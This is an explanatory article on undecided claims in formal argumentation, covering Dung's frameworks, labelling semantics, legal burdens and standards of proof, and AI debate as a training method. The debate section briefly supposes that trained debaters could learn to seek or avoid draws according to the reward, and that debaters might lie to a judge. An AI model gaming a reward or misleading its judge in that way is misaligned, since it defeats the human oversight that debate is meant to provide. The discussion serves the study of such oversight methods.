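# Undecided claims in formal argumentation and AI debate: burden of proof, tie-breaking and training rewards

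## What does it mean for a claim to be undecided?

Formal argumentation is a field between logic and artificial intelligence that studies which arguments a reasonable person can accept when arguments conflict. Unlike a mathematical proof, an argument stays open to challenge. A good objection can defeat it, and a good answer to that objection can restore it. Considering all the objections and answers resolves most conflicts, but two arguments may each be a sound objection to the other, with no further reason to favor either. The theory then allows a third status, undecided, besides accepted and rejected.

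Logicians can leave a claim in that third status, but people who have to act on the outcome of an argument often cannot. A civil court, for example, has to find for one party. The same problem arises in AI debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about a question, a judge picks the winner, and the winner receives a reward. Courts have long-standing rules about who loses when the evidence leaves a fact in doubt, argumentation theorists have built formal models of those rules, and the designers of AI debates need similar ones. All these rules apply when the arguments have failed to settle a claim, so we first need to define that condition.

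### Arguments and attacks

The standard model is the *argumentation framework*, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung defined in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). A framework is a pair (Ar, att), where Ar is a set of arguments and att ⊆ Ar × Ar records which arguments attack which. The pair (a, b) belongs to att when a attacks b. A framework can be drawn with dots for arguments and arrows for attacks. The model leaves out everything else about the arguments, including their wording, authors and strength.

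Dung's first example is a quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. I blames A's government for blocking peace talks by refusing to recognise I's government. A replies that I's government does not recognise A's either. At this point neither has won. Then I adds that A's government is a terrorist government, which would justify I's government in refusing to recognise it. In Dung's framework, I's first argument and A's reply attack each other, and I's second argument attacks A's reply. Dung sums up the example with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", because I wins if the exchange stops there.

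### The three labels

A *labelling* gives every argument in a framework exactly one of three labels. *In* means that the reasoner accepts the argument, *out* means that the reasoner rejects it, and *undecided* means that the reasoner abstains. Plenty of labellings are foolish (one could mark everything *in*, attacks notwithstanding), so the theory needs a test for the reasonable ones. Caminada, in *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*, proposed a test with two conditions, and a labelling that meets both for every argument is a *complete labelling*:

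1. An argument is *in* if and only if all its attackers are *out*.
2. An argument is *out* if and only if at least one of its attackers is *in*.

An argument with no attackers meets the first condition trivially, so it is always *in*. Together, the two conditions also determine when an argument can be undecided. None of its attackers can be *in*, or it would be *out*, and at least one must not be *out*, or it would be *in*. That attacker must therefore be undecided too. So the reasoner may abstain only when the grounds for accepting and the grounds for rejecting are both missing. This restriction depends on the "if and only if" in the conditions. If both said only "only if", a reasoner could mark every argument in every framework undecided without violating either one.

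A framework can have several complete labellings. Caminada reads each as a position that a reasonable agent could hold, meaning that others may disagree with it but cannot find an inconsistency in it. A *semantics* is a rule that picks among these positions, and three semantics matter most here.

The *grounded labelling* is the most cautious complete labelling, because it has the smallest set of accepted arguments. Every framework has exactly one. *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, gives a procedure for finding it. The procedure first marks every unattacked argument *in* and everything those arguments attack *out*. It then marks *in* any argument whose attackers are all *out*, marks that argument's targets *out*, and repeats this step until a round changes nothing. Any argument that still has no label is undecided.

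A *preferred labelling*, by contrast, is a complete labelling that accepts as much as possible, meaning that no other complete labelling accepts all the same arguments and more. Every framework has at least one preferred labelling, and some have several. A *stable labelling* is a complete labelling with no undecided arguments. It suits someone who needs a verdict on every argument, but some frameworks have no stable labelling.

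### Three frameworks worked by hand

Three tiny frameworks, all from Caminada's paper, show how the conditions operate.

In the first, A attacks B and B attacks C. Nothing attacks A, so A is *in*. B has an attacker that is *in*, so B is *out*. C's only attacker is *out*, so C is *in*. Each label is forced, so this is the only complete labelling.

In the second, D and E attack each other. Dung's version is a well-known puzzle in which Richard Nixon is not a pacifist because he is a Republican, and is a pacifist because he is a Quaker. If D is *in*, E is *out* because its attacker is accepted, and D can be *in* because its only attacker is *out*. The reverse, with E *in* and D *out*, also works. If D is undecided, E cannot be *in*, because its attacker is not *out*, and it cannot be *out*, because its attacker is not *in*. E is therefore undecided, and by the same reasoning so is D, which gives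 a third complete labelling.

The third framework has a single argument, F, which attacks itself, roughly as the remark "nobody in this room can be believed" does when someone in the room makes it. F can't be *in*, because its attacker would then have to be *out*, and its attacker is F. F can't be *out* either, because it would then need an attacker that is *in*, and its only attacker is F. F is therefore labelled undecided.

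| Framework | Complete labellings | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A attacks B, B attacks C | (1) A *in*, B *out*, C *in* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D and E attack each other | (1) D *in*, E *out*; (2) D *out*, E *in*; (3) both undecided | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| F attacks itself | (1) F undecided | 1 | 1 | none |

D and F are both undecided in the grounded labelling. A bolder reasoner can accept either D or E and defend that choice, but any reasoner who respects the two conditions must leave F undecided. The labels do not determine whether accepting an argument should require it to be *in* under every permitted labelling (skeptical acceptance) or under at least one (credulous acceptance). Below, "undecided" means undecided in the grounded labelling unless stated otherwise.

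### Without a cycle, nothing stays undecided

Every undecided argument has an undecided attacker, which has an undecided attacker of its own, and so on. In a finite framework, this chain must eventually return to an argument it has already passed, forming a cycle of attacks. A finite framework without cycles therefore leaves nothing undecided. The grounded procedure gives the same result. Without cycles, some argument has no attacker, so it is *in* and its targets are *out*. If any arguments remain, at least one has only attackers that are *out*, so it is *in* too, and the procedure repeats until every argument is labelled. Dung proved a slightly more general theorem, which also covers infinite frameworks as long as no chain of attackers runs back forever. Such a framework has exactly one complete labelling, which is grounded, preferred and stable.

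A cycle leaves something undecided only when no accepted argument from outside breaks it. In the dispute between I and A, I's first argument and A's reply form a cycle because they attack each other. But I's second argument also attacks A's reply and has no attacker, so it is *in*. A's reply is therefore *out*, and I's first argument is *in*.

The length of the cycle also matters. Dung showed that in a finite framework with no odd-length cycles, every preferred labelling is stable, so a reasoner who is willing to take sides can always decide every argument. Frameworks with odd cycles have no such guarantee. F is a cycle of length one, and three arguments that each attack the next in a ring behave the same way, since their only complete labelling marks all three undecided.

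Dung used a matchmaking problem to argue that a framework can lack a stable labelling without containing a mistake. Five people look for partners. Two of them love each other, and the other three love one another in a ring, each preferring the next. The couple can marry, but no arrangement among the three will hold, because in any pair one partner would rather leave for the person left over. Dung concluded that the model is correct and the difficulty lies in the situation it describes.

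### Undecided, false, unproven and fifty-fifty

The theory separates several conditions that people confuse in everyday speech. Falsehood is the easiest to distinguish from being undecided. An argument is *out* only when the reasoner accepts an argument that attacks it, and no accepted argument attacks an undecided one. Even when an argument is *out*, its claim may be true, because the labels apply to arguments and a claim can have more than one argument supporting it. For example, a student who reaches the right answer through a faulty calculation has given a bad argument for a true conclusion.

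"Unproven" is a wider notion than undecided. Baroni, Giacomin and Liao (2017), in *Dealing with Unknowability in Formal Argumentation*, sort propositions into four states. A proposition is accepted if it has an undefeated argument in its favour, and rejected if its negation has one. It is unknown if there are no arguments on either side, or only defeated ones. It is contradictory if it has an argument that is only provisionally defeated, as happens when two equally good arguments attack each other. All the states except the first are ways of being unproven, but only the last corresponds to the undecided label. For example, the claim that a new drug works is unknown if nobody has tested the drug, and undecided if two equally careful trials disagree. More evidence would help in both cases, but it would be wrong to call the untested claim disputed.

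The same paper describes a further condition that is easy to mistake for indecision, in which there is a positive argument that nobody can know the answer. In its example, a football team with good players faces a team with bad ones. Ordinarily one would predict a win for the good team, but it has injuries, and a rule in the example makes the strength of an injured team unknowable. The argument based on this rule defeats the argument that the team is strong, and with it the prediction. The reasoner then accepts the conclusion "the result of this match is unknowable", which is a definite verdict about the limits of knowledge, and nothing in the framework is undecided.

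A reasoner may also leave an argument unlabelled because nobody needs a label for it. Baroni, Giacomin and Liao's *I don’t care, I don’t know . . . I know too much!* discusses a system that gives such arguments a fourth label, "don't care". An argument can get this label even when the rest of the framework already determines its status, so the label doesn't indicate doubt. This matters in debates, which usually examine a small part of what could be said. A point that neither side raised is unexamined, and calling it undecided would wrongly imply that the debaters had tried to settle it.

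Undecided does not mean "50% likely". A framework contains no numbers. If someone is certain that a coin is fair, the argument that heads has a probability of one half is *in*. Undecided labels also combine differently from probabilities, as in an example Caminada discusses. Lars has a Norwegian mother and a Dutch father, and both Norwegians and the Dutch like ice-skating. The arguments "Lars likes ice-skating because he is Norwegian" and "Lars likes ice-skating because he is Dutch" attack each other because he can have only one nationality. The grounded labelling leaves both undecided, so no accepted argument supports the conclusion that Lars likes ice-skating. But someone who gave each nationality a probability of one half, and assumed that all Norwegians and all Dutch people like ice-skating, would give that conclusion a probability of one.

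Many readers will side with the gambler. Caminada answers that the step to "Lars likes ice-skating either way" assumes that one of the two arguments must be *in*, and that the self-attacking argument F shows no rule can label every argument either *in* or *out*. This is a fair defence of the third label in general, but it is less persuasive about Lars, who does have one nationality or the other.

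### Debate between AI systems

AI debate began as an answer to a problem of supervision. People train AI systems partly by rating their output, but the ratings lose their value once the output is too difficult for the rater to assess. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two systems should argue in front of the rater. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge, who may know far less than either system, reads the exchange and names the winner. Each system trains to maximise its chance of winning, and the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side gains exactly what the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a debater can lead the judge step by step to one small point that the judge can check. For example, if asked where to go on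 holiday, one system might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can then focus on the passport instead of comparing everything about the two places.

Such an exchange can be modelled as a framework in which each statement is an argument that attacks the statement it answers. If statements attack only earlier ones, the result is a tree, which has no cycles, so every argument ends up *in* or *out*. An undecided label can then arise only if the modeller adds a cycle or the judge cannot settle a leaf, which is a statement nobody has answered. The modeller would add a cycle, for instance, by treating the rival answers "Alaska" and "Bali" as attacks on each other.

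The bare framework does not capture the second case. A leaf has no attackers, so it is *in*, even if the judge cannot tell whether it is true. As a limiting example, Irving and colleagues point out that two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. If a branch ends with "the coin came up heads", the framework accepts that claim merely because the debate stopped there.

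The modeller can repair this by adding an argument, u, that attacks both itself and the leaf. Like F, u is undecided in every complete labelling. The leaf now cannot be *in*, because u is not *out*, and it cannot be *out*, because none of its attackers is *in*, so it is undecided, as it should be. If the judge later sees the coin and it shows heads, the modeller deletes u and the leaf is *in* again. If it shows tails, the modeller replaces u with an unattacked argument against the leaf, and the leaf is *out*. The judge's knowledge thus enters the framework as a fixed input from outside. Argumentation theorists already use such inputs when they evaluate one part of a large framework separately from the rest.

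A modeller could instead let "heads" and "tails" attack each other, which looks more natural. But a preferred labelling may then accept "heads", even though the judge has no way to see whether it is true. With u, the leaf stays undecided under every semantics that picks from the complete labellings, but the framework has no stable labelling, even if every other branch of the debate is decided.

A logician can label a leaf undecided and stop there, but in training the judge's verdict must supply a numerical reward. In the first experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued over which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a judge, itself a small neural network. The judge gave the win to whichever of the two claimed digits had the higher score, so every game had a winner, however thin the evidence. Allowing draws would leave the problem in place, because a draw also needs a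 reward, and the debaters will learn to seek or avoid draws depending on its size. Irving and colleagues saw part of the problem and suggested that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. A debater might claim that a certain board game cannot be resolved within a hundred moves and then play for delay, and the opponent would refute the claim by winning sooner. The judge then has a different question to decide, which it may be able to settle. If it can't, the designers still need a rule, fixed in advance, for which debater loses.

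## Is choosing between skeptical and credulous acceptance the same as placing a burden of proof?

In some disputes, choosing between skeptical and credulous acceptance amounts to placing a burden of proof, but this does not hold in general. Skeptical acceptance requires an argument to be accepted in every permitted labelling, so any remaining doubt counts against it. Credulous acceptance requires this in at least one labelling, so doubt counts in the argument's favour. A burden of proof works in a similar way, since it makes one side lose when doubt remains. Demanding skeptical acceptance therefore seems to put the burden on whoever makes a claim, while allowing credulous acceptance seems to put it on whoever objects.

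### The case for the equation

Suppose a claimant relies on D and an objector answers with E, where D and E attack each other. One preferred labelling has D *in* and the other has it *out*. If D needs skeptical acceptance, it fails and the claimant loses. If credulous acceptance is enough, D passes and the objector loses.

In *Argumentation and Standards of Proof*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007) matched the kinds of acceptance to legal standards of proof. In their example, G and H attack each other, both attack J, J attacks K, and a separate argument L has no attackers. L is *in* under the grounded labelling, which they compare to proof beyond doubt. K is undecided under the grounded labelling but *in* under both preferred labellings, because J is *out* whether the reasoner accepts G or H. They compare this to proof beyond reasonable doubt. G and H are each *in* under one preferred labelling,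 which corresponds to a "scintilla of evidence", the lowest standard on their list.

Nothing in the example corresponds to the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in civil cases, because a framework does not record which of two rival arguments is stronger. Atkinson and Bench-Capon considered adding that information as probabilities. If G had probability 0.7 and H had 0.3, the labelling that accepts G would also have probability 0.7. But they doubted that such numbers are normally available, and preferred to rank the witnesses behind the arguments by credibility. Even with better numbers, a standard of proof would set only how strong a case must be, and someone would still have to decide which side must meet it.

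The example also shows that "skeptical acceptance" can mean acceptance in every preferred labelling or in every complete labelling. K meets only the first condition, because it is undecided in the grounded labelling, which is complete. Credulous acceptance is the same for preferred and complete labellings, since every complete labelling can be extended to a preferred one.

### Two discussion games

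Better support for the equation comes from Caminada, in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, who describes games in which two players argue over whether to accept an argument. The *preferred game* tests whether the argument is *in* in at least one preferred labelling. Its players are M, who defends the argument, and S, who questions M as Socrates might. The rules are:

1. M opens by claiming that the argument is *in*.
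2. S names an attacker of any argument that M has claimed so far, and asks why that attacker is *out*.
3. M answers with an argument that attacks the one S has just named.
4. S may not repeat a move, but M may.
5. S wins if both players have used the same argument, or if M cannot move. M wins if S cannot move.

Suppose M claims that D is *in*. S replies that E must then be *out*, and asks on what grounds. M answers that D is *in*, since the rules allow M to repeat the opening move. E is the only attacker of D, and S has already used it, so S has no move left and M wins. M could defend E in the same way.

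The *grounded game* tests whether an argument is *in* in the grounded labelling, and therefore in every complete labelling. The proponent opens by claiming that the argument has to be the case. The opponent replies that one of its attackers can be the case, or at least cannot be ruled out, and the proponent must answer with an argument against that attacker. The opponent must concede an argument if it has no attackers or they have all been retracted, and must retract an attacker after conceding an argument against it. The proponent wins when the opponent concedes the original argument. If either player puts forward an argument already used in the discussion, the game stops and the opponent wins.

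In the framework where A attacks B and B attacks C, the proponent can win the game for C. The proponent says that C has to be the case, the opponent brings up B, and the proponent answers with A. Nothing attacks A, so the opponent concedes A, retracts B and concedes C. The proponent loses the game for D, because D and E attack each other. The proponent says that D has to be the case, and the opponent replies that E can be. The only argument against E is D, which the proponent has already used, and repeating it ends the game with a win for the opponent. Caminada explains this rule by saying that the proponent "has burden of proof" and must keep the discussion from going around in circles, while the opponent only has to cast enough doubt.

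An older version, the Standard Grounded Game, shows the contrast with the preferred game more clearly. The players take turns naming an attacker of the previous argument, the proponent may not repeat a move, and whoever moves last wins. If the proponent plays D and the opponent replies with E, the proponent loses because it cannot repeat D. The rule against repetition applies to the proponent here and to the questioner in the preferred game, and in both games the player it applies to loses the circular exchange between D and E. A single win proves little in the Standard Grounded Game, because the opponent may have chosen a poor reply, so the proponent needs a strategy that beats every reply.

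Whether D is accepted depends on whether it may defend itself against E. *Abduction and Dialogical Proof in Argumentation and Logic Programming* (2014) allows this in credulous dialogues, where a speaker may defend an argument with any argument, including the one under attack. In the grounded game, the defence must come from a different argument.

### What the choice leaves open

Each game begins when one player puts forward an argument, and the semantics does not determine who that player is. A player who defends either D or E wins the preferred game and loses the grounded game. Skeptical acceptance therefore doesn't settle a dispute between two people about Nixon's pacifism, since each learns only that their own argument has failed. A burden of proof includes the decision needed to get a winner, which is that one argument, say D, is under test and that E's side wins if D fails.

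The same gap appears in work that ranks semantics by how skeptical they are. In *Towards a Formalization of Skepticism in Extension-based Argumentation Semantics*, Baroni, Giacomin and Guida defined two such rankings by comparing the sets of arguments that each semantics accepts. Under the weak relation, one semantics is at least as skeptical as a second if every set the second accepts contains a set the first accepts. The strong relation also requires every set the first accepts to lie inside some set the second accepts. Grounded semantics is more skeptical than preferred semantics under both.

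The weak and strong relations give different results for a reasoner who picks D and ignores E. Preferred semantics allows {D} and {E}, while this reasoner allows only {D}. Under the weak relation, preferred semantics is more skeptical than the reasoner, which fits the intuition that picking a side is bolder. Under the strong relation, the two are incomparable, because {E} is not a subset of any set the reasoner accepts. A second reasoner who always picks E is neither more nor less skeptical than the first under either relation, yet the two reasoners decide the dispute in opposite ways. A scale of skepticism therefore measures how much a reasoner commits to, but not which side the reasoner favours, which a burden of proof must specify.

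A further difficulty is that the burden of proof can fall on different parties for different issues in the same case, whereas a semantics applies to the whole framework. Prakken and Sartor's *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* describes a contract dispute in which the plaintiff must persuade the court that the defendant accepted an offer. If the defendant replies that she was insane at the time, she must persuade the court of that. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the plaintiff therefore loses on the issue of acceptance and the defendant loses on the issue of insanity.

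Neither skeptical nor credulous acceptance gives the right result in both of the following situations. In the first, the only doubt is whether the offer was accepted, so the plaintiff's argument and a witness's denial attack each other. The plaintiff should lose, and does under skeptical acceptance, but wins under credulous acceptance. In the second, the only doubt is whether the defendant was sane. The argument that she was insane attacks the plaintiff's argument, and that insanity argument and a psychiatrist's report that she was sane attack each other. The plaintiff should win, and does under credulous acceptance, because one preferred labelling accepts both the report and the plaintiff's argument. The plaintiff loses under skeptical acceptance, because the other preferred labelling accepts that the defendant was insane. A judge would therefore have to be skeptical about whether the offer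 was accepted and credulous about the defendant's sanity in the same case.

Van Gijzel and Prakken (2012) point out that Atkinson and Bench-Capon define their standards of proof globally, while Carneades, a logical model and software toolbox for argument, lets its user give each proposition its own standard. In *The Burden of Persuasion in Abstract Argumentation*, Kampik, Gabbay and Sartor (2021) place burdens on individual arguments and say that their model is "not merely" a test of credulous or skeptical acceptance. They still suggest using both tests once the burdens have narrowed down the reasonable positions, by asking whether the burdened arguments belong to all the remaining positions and whether the unburdened ones belong to at least one.

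### Finer verdicts

Skeptical and credulous acceptance each give a yes or a no. Wu and Caminada (2010), in *A Labelling-Based Justification Status of Arguments*, keep more information by defining an argument's *justification status* as the set of labels it gets across all complete labellings. The three labels (*in*, *out* and *undecided*) have eight subsets, but only six can occur. The empty set can't, because every framework has a complete labelling. The set {in, out} can't either, because an argument that is *in* in one complete labelling and *out* in another is always undecided in the grounded labelling, which is also complete. The grounded labelling accepts only what every complete labelling accepts, so it cannot accept this argument. It cannot reject the argument either, because it would have to accept one of the argument's attackers, and these are all *out* wherever the argument is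 *in*.

The table lists the six statuses from strongest to weakest, although Wu and Caminada do not rank the two borderline statuses against each other. The last three columns show who wins under three rules: the claimant needs skeptical acceptance in the complete labellings, the claimant needs only credulous acceptance, or the objector must show that the argument is *out* in every complete labelling.

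| Possible labels | Wu and Caminada's name | Example | Skeptical acceptance needed | Credulous acceptance enough | Objector must refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | strong accept | L | claimant | claimant | claimant |
| in, undecided | weak accept | K | objector | claimant | claimant |
| in, out, undecided | undetermined borderline | G, H | objector | claimant | claimant |
| undecided | determined borderline | F | objector | objector | claimant |
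| out, undecided | weak reject | J | objector | objector | claimant |
| out | strong reject | B, when A attacks it | objector | objector | objector |

The grounded labelling leaves the four middle rows undecided. Requiring skeptical acceptance gives all four to the objector, as a burden of proof on the claimant should. A full burden on the objector would give all four to the claimant, but credulous acceptance gives the claimant only two. The self-attacking argument F is one of the other two. If M claims in the preferred game that F is *in*, S can name F as its own attacker, and S wins because both players have used the same argument.

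This exception would disappear if every argument had to be either *in* or *out*. Caminada notes that an argument is *in* under every stable labelling exactly when none of its attackers is *in* under any stable labelling. Requiring skeptical acceptance from the claimant would then be the same as letting the objector win with a credulously accepted attack. Here, choosing between skeptical and credulous acceptance comes closest to placing a burden of proof, though someone must still decide whose claim is being tested. But this depends on the framework having a stable labelling, and a framework containing only F has none.

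The two borderline statuses would mean different things to a judge. Wu and Caminada illustrate the framework of G, H, J and K with a story about testimony. Alice says that Carole hates David (G), Bob says that Carole does not know David (H), Carole says that David is unreliable (J), and David has a reputation for being trustworthy (K). G and H can each get all three labels, so a judge could coherently believe either Alice or Bob, and a reason to trust one over the other would settle the matter. Neither accepting nor rejecting F is coherent, so a judge who ruled either way could not justify the ruling from the arguments. The two models of the unrevealed coin differ in the same way. "Heads" can get all three labels when it and "tails" attack each other, but it can only be undecided when u attacks it.

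Wu and Caminada also assign a status to conclusions, giving each one the best label among the arguments for it. In one example, John says that a suspect stabbed the victim and Bob says that the suspect shot the victim. The two accounts conflict, but either would make the suspect the killer. As in the case of Lars and ice-skating, each argument can get any of the three labels, but the conclusion, here that the suspect killed the victim, can only be *in* or undecided, which makes it a weak accept. Wu and Caminada think that a weak accept might be enough for deciding whether to take a friend to the ice rink, but not for sending someone to prison. They read "beyond reasonable doubt" as requiring an accepted argument for guilt in every complete labelling.

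Atkinson and Bench-Capon tied the same legal phrase to the preferred labellings. If their version is applied to conclusions, the suspect would be convicted, because each preferred labelling contains an accepted argument that the suspect was the killer. So two reasonable formal readings of one standard of proof give different verdicts in the same murder case, and the labels don't determine which reading is right. Wu and Caminada leave that choice to the user, under the motto "we report, you decide".

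Their scheme does blur one distinction that matters to a court. A conclusion that nobody has argued for gets the label *out*, just like a conclusion whose arguments have all been defeated. Odekerken, Bex and colleagues, in *Computing the justification status of literals in polynomial time*, separate the two. They give each statement one of four statuses:

- *Unsatisfiable*: no argument for the statement exists.
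- *Defended*: the grounded labelling accepts an argument for it.
- *Out*: there are arguments for it, but the grounded labelling rejects them all.
- *Blocked*: there are arguments for it, none of them accepted, and at least one of them undecided.

A judge who learns that a statement is unsatisfiable knows that evidence is missing and can ask for some. If the statement is blocked, the judge has an undefeated argument for it and needs either a reason to prefer one side or a rule about who loses. But Odekerken and colleagues use only the grounded labelling, so "blocked" covers both the clash between G and H and the self-attack of F, and the two schemes therefore complement each other.

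### How people judge conflicting arguments

In 2018, Cramer and Guillaume's *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* examined which kind of acceptance people use when they evaluate arguments, testing 130 undergraduates at the University of Luxembourg. They first ran two pilot studies, with 27 students and 14 experts in argumentation, to check that readers saw the intended attacks. This mattered because an earlier study by other researchers had used attacks meant to go in one direction, and only 17% of the students in the pilot read them that way.

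In the main experiment, each participant read three to five arguments and marked each one as accept, reject or undecided. They then discussed their answers in small groups and gave a final individual judgment. The analysis included only these final judgments. The arguments came from news reports, scientific publications or the output of a calculation tool, and formed one of three frameworks.

Forty-five participants received the first framework, a simple chain in which A attacks B and B attacks C. All the standard semantics predict the same answers for it, and most participants gave those answers.

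Sixty participants judged the second framework, which consists of arguments G, H, J and K. In the scientific version, an old encyclopaedia says that amylase is an enzyme (K) and a later article denies it (J). Two further studies correct the article, but one calls amylase an active enzyme (G) and the other an inactive one (H). Most participants marked G and H undecided, accepted K and rejected J. On J and K, where the semantics give different results, preferred semantics predicted 100% of the responses in the scientific version, 97.5% in the calculation version and 67.5% in the news version. Grounded semantics predicted 0%, 2.5% and 27.5%, respectively.

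These participants abstained on G and H and accepted what followed either way, which is skeptical acceptance in the preferred labellings. A credulous reasoner could have accepted either G or H. But the wording of the scientific example may have helped the participants. Both of the conflicting studies call amylase an enzyme, so a reader could accept K on that shared point without thinking about labellings.

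The third framework replaced G and H with a ring of three arguments, each attacking the next and all attacking J. The 25 participants who saw it again mostly rejected J and accepted K, although grounded and preferred semantics leave both undecided. Only 12% of the responses on J and K matched those two semantics. Another 56% matched CF2, a semantics that lets a reasoner choose one argument from a ring with an odd number of arguments, and 32% matched neither prediction. This result comes from one set of scientific arguments, and Cramer and Guillaume suspect that some participants distrusted K because it cited an encyclopaedia from 1962. Background knowledge probably also affected responses to the news items, one of which claimed that Donald Trump had shot a lion.

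*Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) describes a follow-up that used a fictional setting to reduce such effects. In it, 61 students looked for buried treasure on an island whose inhabitants accused one another of being untrustworthy. The twelve frameworks contained 60 arguments in total. Grounded semantics did much better than in the earlier study, predicting 75.0% of the judgments, compared with 75.5% for CF2 and 68.4% for preferred semantics.

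The averages combine two groups. Of the 49 participants whose answers were mostly coherent, 22 matched the grounded prediction in every coherent answer they gave. They could do this easily by marking an argument undecided whenever there was some reason for doubt, because the grounded labelling left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. The other 27 came closer to CF2, which predicted 79.8% of their judgments. Cramer and Guillaume tentatively suggest that the longer and harder puzzles pushed more people towards the simple strategy than in 2018. If so, people's skepticism depends partly on how tired or confused the material makes them, which is a poor basis for deciding who should lose a dispute.

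Both experiments also gave participants a starting presumption. The 2018 instructions told them to accept an argument unless the other arguments gave reasons to reject it, and the island instructions told them to trust an islander unless they had good reason not to. A worked example in the island study had two islanders accuse each other and gave "undecided" as the answer for both. Participants could always choose that answer, and nobody asked them which islander should lose.

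## Who loses in law when the evidence leaves a fact open?

Unlike the students in these experiments, who could answer "undecided", judges have a legal duty to give judgment and may not answer *non liquet* ("it is not clear"). *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) describes what judges do instead. If the law has a gap, the judge can reason by analogy or from general principles, or dismiss the claim. If the evidence is too thin or contradictory, the judge applies a burden-of-proof rule, which determines who bears the consequences of an unproven fact.

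A court that refused to rule on whether an alleged debtor owes money would not be neutral, because the money would stay with the debtor. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) discusses a similar example from the evidence scholar J. H. Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M not to. M will invest only after learning that the property is profitable, so if M remains in doubt, B wins without having to argue. Wigmore called A's burden the "risk of nonpersuasion". B still has a reason to argue, because B cannot tell how little it might take to convince M.

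A burden-of-proof rule helps only if the judge notices that the evidence is insufficient. Linna and Linna see this as a problem for language models, which often express great confidence in wrong answers. A model that doesn't notice the doubt will rule on the weak evidence without applying the burden-of-proof rule.

### Three burdens in one lawsuit

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for several different things, and the contract dispute described earlier helps distinguish them. The plaintiff says the defendant accepted his offer, and she replies that she was insane at the time.

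The *burden of production* is the duty to bring some evidence for a point before the court considers it. A little evidence is enough, as long as reasonable people could disagree about the point. If the party brings less, the judge decides the point against that party as a matter of law, and in a jury trial the jurors never consider it. The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses on a point if doubt remains after all the evidence. The law assigns these two burdens but not the *tactical burden*, which lies at any moment on whichever party would probably lose if the trial stopped there.

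The table follows the lawsuit step by step.

| Step | Burden of production | Tactical burden afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The plaintiff claims that the defendant accepted his offer. | The plaintiff must bring evidence of acceptance. | plaintiff |
| 2. Two witnesses testify that she accepted. | The plaintiff has met it. | defendant |
| 3. The defendant gives reasons to distrust the witnesses. | No new burden | plaintiff |
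| 4. The plaintiff produces a letter of acceptance. | No new burden | defendant |
| 5. The defendant says that she was insane and hands in a medical statement. | The defendant must bring evidence of insanity, and has. | plaintiff |
| 6. The plaintiff brings evidence that the statement may not be authentic. | No new burden | defendant |

The burden of persuasion does not shift during the trial. The plaintiff bears it for acceptance and the defendant for insanity, because civil courts generally make the claimant prove the facts that create a contract and the other party prove any exception. If the trial ends after step 6 and the judge cannot tell whether the medical statement is authentic, the plaintiff wins.

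A burden of production ends once the party has brought enough evidence, and it never passes to the other side. The defendant's burden in step 5 is a new one, on a different issue. Wigmore thought that the duty to produce evidence does shift during a trial. Prakken and Sartor, following the legal scholar C. R. Williams, answer that he confused this duty with the tactical burden, which can move back and forth any number of times. The tactical burden is heavier for the party with the burden of persuasion. In step 3 the defendant only has to make the judge doubt that she accepted, whereas in step 4 the plaintiff has to remove that doubt.

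In a criminal trial, the burdens on a single issue can fall on different parties. An accused person who pleads self-defence must bring some evidence of it, but the prosecution must then disprove it. In Dutch and Italian civil procedure, the judge must accept a factual claim that the other party does not contest, even if nobody has given evidence for it.

### Standards of proof and exact ties

The standard of proof depends on the kind of case. Civil courts usually require proof on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some American civil cases use an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence. The lowest standard, a "scintilla of evidence", applies to the burden of production.

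In an exact tie, neither side meets any standard of proof above a scintilla, so the party with the burden of persuasion loses. On the balance of probabilities, who bears the burden matters only in a tie, because otherwise the stronger case wins. Under a higher standard, the burden also decides cases in which one side is ahead but not by enough to meet the standard, so who bears it matters more as the standard rises.

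Carneades, the argument toolbox mentioned earlier, turns these standards into exact tests. In *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) count an argument for or against a statement if its premises hold. They distribute the burden of production by sorting premises into three types. Whoever puts forward an argument must support its *ordinary premises*, such as the claim that the defendant accepted the offer. An *assumption* holds until someone questions it. An *exception*, such as insanity, blocks the argument only if the other side supports it.

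The 2007 model has three standards of proof. A statement meets the *scintilla of evidence* standard if at least one argument for it has premises that hold. It meets the *best argument* standard if one such argument has priority over every argument against it. It meets the *dialectical validity* standard if there is at least one argument for it and none against it. Gordon and colleagues did not claim that any of these adequately models a legal standard.

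Carneades has no undecided label. If the arguments for and against a statement are equally strong, both the statement and its negation fail the best argument standard. A modeller can make the other side lose the tie by reversing the test, so that the statement is acceptable unless the best argument against it has priority.

### One set of weights, four standards

A later version of Carneades adds numbers. In the account that Gordon and Walton (2010) give in *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens*, an audience, such as a judge or jury, gives each argument a weight from 0 to 1. Let P be the greatest weight among the arguments for a statement, and C the greatest weight among those against it, counting only arguments whose premises hold and whose exceptions do not. The standards also use three thresholds, α, β and γ:

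- *Scintilla of evidence*: there is at least one argument for the statement.
- *Preponderance of the evidence*: there is at least one argument for the statement, and P > C.
- *Clear and convincing evidence*: the statement meets the preponderance standard, P > α, and P − C > β.
- *Beyond reasonable doubt*: the statement meets the clear and convincing standard, and C < γ.

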